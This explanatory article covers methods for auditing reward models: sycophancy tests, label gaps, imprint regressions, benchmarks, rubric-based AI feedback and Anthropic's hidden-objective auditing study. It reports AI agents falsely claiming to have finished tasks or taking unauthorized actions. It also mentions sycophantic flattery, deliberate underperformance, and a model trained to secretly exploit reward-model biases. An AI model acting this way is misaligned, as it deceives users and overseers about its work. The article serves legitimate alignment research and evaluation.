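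OpenAI faced a similar conflict after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusional beliefs. Experts interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries considered it safer, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Designers' goals of making an assistant frank and getting people to use it more often can conflict, so labels that favor flattery may make the assistant less frank but help increase its use.

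Votes also don't reflect problems that users can't see. Someone who reads an AI agent's report may not know that it deleted a file or never ran a check it claims to have run. In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking of agents that also uses signals such as file downloads and users' corrections. In October it added an Alignment Index, based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models, that measures failures such as taking unauthorized actions and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Even the most advanced models still failed in these ways.

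## Methods for checking a reward model against intended goals

Outsiders can rarely trace a chatbot's fault to its source, but designers have the labels, the reward model and the policy, so they can check each one. The steps below use one goal as an example, that an assistant should correct users who are wrong. The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

### Write the goal as a testable feature

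To test a goal like "correct the user when the user is wrong", designers need to specify which of two answers should score higher. If the user makes a false claim, an answer that corrects it should score higher than an otherwise equal answer that endorses it. If the claim is true, the answer that agrees should score higher. Without the second condition, a reward model that favoured contradicting everyone would pass. Designers should also list features that shouldn't affect the result, such as length or a warm greeting.

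In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public description of how its models should behave, into 329 items that a grader can score. Each item covers one behaviour, and a higher score always means more of it, so excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback are separate items. They left out behaviours that a grader can't judge, such as deliberate underperformance, which nobody can recognise from a single answer.

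Sycophancy is also hard to judge from one answer, because praise for a poem may be deserved. The first version of the item looked for features such as praising language. In the revised version, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a fresh answer from the same model and checks whether the verdict changes. If the model rates a poem 5 out of 5 when the user says they love it and 3 when the user gives no opinion, the first answer counts as sycophantic, even if the 5 is well argued.

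### Check the pairs, then the labels

In the running example, the designers have 50,000 pairs of answers, and 3,000 of the prompts contain a false claim. Both answers correct the claim in 1,900 of these pairs, and both endorse it in 700. Only the remaining 400 can show whether annotators prefer correction. If the correcting answer is also the longer one in 340 of them, a preference for correction will be hard to separate from a preference for length. The designers can still add better-balanced pairs cheaply before they pay for labels. The feature discovery method of Movva and colleagues can reveal other differences that nobody thought to list.

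Next, the designers compare the labels with their own choices. Annotators chose the agreeing answer in 240 of the 400 pairs, or 60%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The designers discuss 100 of these pairs, selected at random, and choose the agreeing answer in 4.

That is a large annotation gap, but the labels don't show what caused it. To find out, the designers can give some annotators a reliable source on each disputed fact and ask them to choose again. If these annotators now pick the agreeing answer 15% of the time, most of the gap came from not knowing the facts. If they still pick it 55% of the time, they may like agreement or think the instructions call for it, and clearer instructions would be a better first remedy than fact-checking.

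### Measure what the reward model rewards

The designers then write 200 new pairs of answers that differ only in whether they endorse a false claim. Designers and annotators choose between them, and the reward model scores them. Suppose people choose at the same rates as before:

| Judge (invented figures) | Chooses the agreeing answer | Score difference in favour of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | 4% | −3.18 |
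| Annotators | 60% | 0.41 |
| Reward model | 71%, as implied by its scores | 0.90 |

On this scale the annotation gap is 3.59 and the learning gap is 0.49. Perfect training would close only the learning gap, and the reward model would still favour agreement. The labels are clearly the bigger problem, even though the figures are rough. The conversion assumes similar choice rates on every pair, and small changes in those rates affect the results. The designers' −3.18, for example, would be −2.75 if they had chosen the agreeing answer 6% of the time.

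Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, developed a broader version of this check, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. They distinguish target features, which designers want a reward model to learn, from spoiler features, which it may learn by accident. GPT-4 Turbo marked whether each answer in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset had each of 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the targets, and the 17 spoilers included eloquence and a positive tone. A regression then estimated how much each feature adds to an answer's score:

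$$r(x,y)=\alpha_x+\sum_i\beta_i\,\phi_i(x,y)+\text{error}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if the answer has feature $i$ and 0 if not, and $\alpha_x$ accounts for whatever the two answers in a pair share. Revel and colleagues call the weight $\beta_i$ the feature's imprint.

One study compared two versions of an open reward model with 435 million parameters. Both had trained on the same three datasets, and one had also trained on HH-RLHF. The study measured each feature's imprint, which is its coefficient in a regression on the model's rewards. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 without HH-RLHF and 2.09 with it, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on HH-RLHF therefore moved the reward model toward one of its intended goals. The remaining reward for eloquence probably didn't come from those labels, since it was larger before the model trained on them. A similar regression on the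 annotators' choices would show how much the labels themselves reward eloquence, but the study doesn't include one.

A second measure, alignment resistance, is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected answer higher. It fell from 43% before training on HH-RLHF to 26% after. In 8% of pairs, the model scored the preferred answer higher before this training but not after.

The name "resistance" is misleading, because even a perfectly faithful reward model would contradict the minority's labels wherever annotators disagree. Many of the contradicted labels also look doubtful. When GPT-4 had a preference, it agreed with the human choice in 34% of pairs where both versions contradicted the label, compared with 86% where both matched it. GPT-4 found no difference on the target features in 73% of all pairs. Revel and colleagues consider noisy labels a significant part of the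 explanation.

Their last measure tests robustness. They used a language model to change the tone of answers in 1% of the pairs while trying to preserve the meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features they tracked, only positivity had a statistically significant effect. Errors became more likely when the chosen answer sounded less positive or the rejected one more positive, but each change raised the odds by only 12–13%.

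### Hold out annotators, domains and base models

A reward model can pass these tests because the tests resemble its training data. In the running example, the designers retrain it without the labels from a fifth of the annotators and test it on those people's choices. Then they retrain it without any medical prompts and test it on medical questions. If the score difference in favour of agreement is still about 0.9 on the held-out annotators' prompts but rises to 1.3 on medical questions, the designers have underestimated the bias in an area where it could do serious harm, and they need more medical pairs.

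They also train a second base model on the full set of labels. If the score difference is 0.45, close to the 0.41 in the labels, the first base model probably caused most of the learning gap. Several training runs from each base model would help rule out chance.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* how much a change of dataset can matter in practice. They trained a reward model from Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human choices about helpfulness. It predicted 79.3% of unseen choices from the same dataset but only 61.0% of those in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on the HH-RLHF choices reached 72.6% there, so noise in those labels doesn't explain the whole drop.

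Some of a reward model's errors in predicting another dataset's preferences may not be learning errors. The two datasets' annotators may have wanted different things, in which case a faithful compression of one group's preferences should predict the other's badly. Preferred answers also differ greatly in length, averaging 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in HH-RLHF. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't separate these causes. Designers could separate them by asking the same annotators to label both kinds of answer.

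Le and colleagues, who mainly study reward models that learn from a smaller model's labels, propose a penalty that keeps the reward model's internal states close to those of its base model. In the same test, from HelpSteer3 to HH-RLHF, the penalty raised the accuracy of the Llama-based model from 54.4% to 61.2% but lowered that of a Qwen-based one from 59.4% to 56.8%. It might also preserve the base model's biases, such as Llama's preference for "freedom" over "love", which these accuracy tests would not detect.

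### Why benchmark accuracy is not enough

Developers can test a reward model quickly on a public benchmark such as RewardBench 2, which contains 1,865 cases in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In five of the areas, each case has one chosen answer and three rejected ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). Malik and colleagues found that reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, and that scores on RewardBench 2 correlate highly with performance in later use.

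Such a benchmark can help developers choose between reward models, but a high score is weak evidence that a model meets a particular goal. If 40 of the 1,865 cases depended on whether an answer corrects a user's false claim, a reward model that got all 40 wrong would lose only 2.1 points.

The correlation between benchmark scores and performance after RLHF may not last. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that as reward models improved, scores on the original RewardBench became negatively correlated with performance after RLHF among the top models.

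*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adapt to what a user asks for. Language models wrote four answers to the same prompt, each in a different style. For a prompt about armed robbery, one answer was a terse, formal definition and another was a long, casual explanation. Language models then wrote a request to suit each answer, such as one for a precise legal definition and one for a safety workshop with teenagers. Each request has two paraphrases. The reward model passes a case if it scores the matching answer highest.

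Qwen3-235B, a general language model prompted to rank the answers, scored highest of the 24 systems. It passed 49.27% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing, but ranked the answers in the same order for all three phrasings only 16% of the time. The best conventional reward model, from the Skywork series, passed 49.16% and kept the same order 58% of the time. It picked the right answer in 70% of pairs, but finding the best of four answers means ranking the right one above all three others. Best-of-N involves many more answers, so a good result on pairs can overstate how well a reward model will do there.

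Language models wrote all the answers in this benchmark, and the answers were meant to differ only in style, so a low score doesn't mean that a reward model fails its designers' goals. A reward model could also follow every style request and still score flattering answers higher.

### Optimize against the reward model

The last step is to train a policy and read its answers. In the running example, the policy endorses false claims 20% of the time before training. Optimization at strength 2 against the reward model, which has a score difference of 0.90, raises this to 60%. A reward model that copied the labels exactly would have a difference of 0.41 and raise it to 36%.

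The designers relabel the 400 pairs, add new ones and retrain the reward model, which now favours correction by 1.5. The same optimization lowers the policy's endorsement of false claims from 20% to about 1%. But on prompts in which the user is right, the policy disputes true claims 15% of the time, up from 3% before training. The reward model has partly learned to reward disagreement, so the designers need more pairs in which the user is right.

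Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of outcome reward bias substitution. In their experiment with a length penalty, the strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. It also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA's open-ended questions from 56% to 41%. The model's confidence also became a less reliable indicator of whether an answer was correct. They suggest that penalizing length discourages hedging, which makes the model sound more certain.

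A length penalty could also affect the goal in the running example. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement, although sycophancy did not change significantly in their training experiment.

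The proof that a fixed test set can't rule out substitution uses four starting policies with the same reward model, correction and test answers. The test results are identical, but after optimization the correction works cleanly for one policy, works with a side effect for another, moves the bias elsewhere for a third and overcorrects for the fourth. For example, one policy's short answers might be concise, while another's might leave out necessary doubts. The same length penalty would improve the first policy's answers and make the second's overconfident.

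They also retested two published bias corrections on five reward models. On one set of prompts, a correction reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers, the four newer reward models now penalized length. In three of the four, this same-prompt correlation was further from zero than before the correction.

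Lamparth and colleagues recommend the following checks for anyone who claims to have removed a bias:

- Optimize against the reward model before and after the correction, with best-of-N or a short run of reinforcement learning.
- Start from at least two policies from different model families.
- Measure correctness along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy, whichever bias the correction targets.
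- Report whether the correction changed the overall scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the drift penalty.

Even these checks can miss a bias that moves to a feature nobody measures, so designers still have to read a sample of the answers.

### Do AI labels avoid annotators' biases?

If annotators depart from the written goals, designers could ask a language model to apply those goals instead. Gaebler and colleagues provide a good test of this proposal. They gave Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B Claude's full constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, and had each model rank candidate answers by the constitution's principles. Each model also scored the answers on 89 of the 329 rubric items, mostly those on which the answers varied enough to be informative. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores, with weights chosen to best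 predict the model's own rankings.

The weight on sycophancy was negative for GPT-OSS, near zero for Qwen and positive for Gemma. With Gemma as the annotator, a more sycophantic answer earned a higher reward than a less sycophantic one with otherwise identical scores, even though no person had ranked the answers and the instructions were against sycophancy. The positive weight could partly reflect grading errors, or a good quality that often accompanies sycophancy but isn't among the 89 items. Still, AI feedback doesn't guarantee labels that match the written goals. Designers need to audit an AI annotator as they would a human one, and the result may depend on which model they use.

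A rubric makes a problem like sycophancy easier to see and correct, because each behaviour has its own weight. Gaebler and colleagues added a penalty for sycophancy. They also applied it when a model moved away from the user's opinion, to avoid rewarding automatic disagreement. They then trained policies on the answers with the highest reward and had the policies rate texts after the user said they liked or disliked them. The penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. It also worked on arguments, although the training texts were poems and mathematical solutions.

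They also tried constraining the signs of the weights, so that desirable behaviours couldn't have negative weights and undesirable ones couldn't have positive weights. The two items about political arguments had no constraint. The AI rankings determined the sizes of the weights. This prevents a positive weight on sycophancy, but a weight of zero only removes the direct reward and doesn't discourage the behaviour. Other items that tend to accompany sycophancy could still reward it indirectly. Experiments with the constrained rewards gave broadly similar results.

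In another experiment, researchers changed increasing numbers of labels about job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes, then trained ordinary and rubric-based reward models. As the number of biased labels grew, policies trained with the ordinary reward models recommended stereotypical jobs more often, and the effect extended to film recommendations. This further supports the weak form of the claim that reward models inherit annotators' biases.

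Rubric-based rewards changed the recommendations little, with or without sign constraints. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their gender, but it can't directly represent which gender should get which job. So the rubric limited the bias by being a less faithful compression of the labels. The comparison somewhat favoured the rubric, because the researchers fitted its weights to the biased job rankings together with unchanged rankings from three other tasks, but trained the ordinary reward models only on job rankings at this stage. They also selected training answers from fixed sets rather than using reinforcement learning, which might exploit the rubric in ways that this method did not.

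### Do audits find what is there?

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would have found a real problem. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases. It also began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly.

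Four teams then looked for anything concerning in the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing behaviour and applying sparse autoencoders to the model's internal states. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find the objective.

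Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result suggests that an outside auditor who can only talk to a chatbot may miss an objective that its developers could find. The exercise also tested a policy, and a reward model may be easier or harder to audit. One advantage is that auditors can use a reward model to score any answer they choose.

Designers could run a similar test on their own audits. In the running example, they could secretly train five copies of the reward model to favour agreement on questions about personal finance and leave five copies unchanged. If the auditors find the bias in four of the five altered copies and wrongly suspect one unchanged copy, the designers have some idea of how much to trust an audit that finds no bias. However, this tests only a bias that someone knew how to plant, and natural ones may be subtler.

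### Who approves the written goals?

All these checks judge the reward model against written goals, so whoever writes the goals has great influence over the result. OpenAI's written standard is its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a shared framework for training and evaluation within the company, and as something the public can criticise and help improve.

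OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. People largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the company turned disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside because they conflicted with its principles or weren't feasible. OpenAI also published the data, so other researchers can look for disagreements that the overall result hides.

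This gives the public a way to challenge the goals, but OpenAI chose the questions and made the final decisions. High overall agreement can hide strong objections from a minority, as can a single reward score. Suppose 90% of people accept a rule about medical advice for an illness, but most people who have the illness reject it. Designers would learn more by asking that group separately than by surveying another thousand people.

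People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. In the running example, 90% of people might approve the rule "correct me when I'm wrong", while 60% of the same people choose the answer that agrees with their own mistake. The designers could show people both results and ask which should guide the assistant. They would also have to ask who decides when a user is wrong. An expert can settle whether muscle turns into fat, but people who want to be corrected about that may not want a company to correct their religious beliefs.
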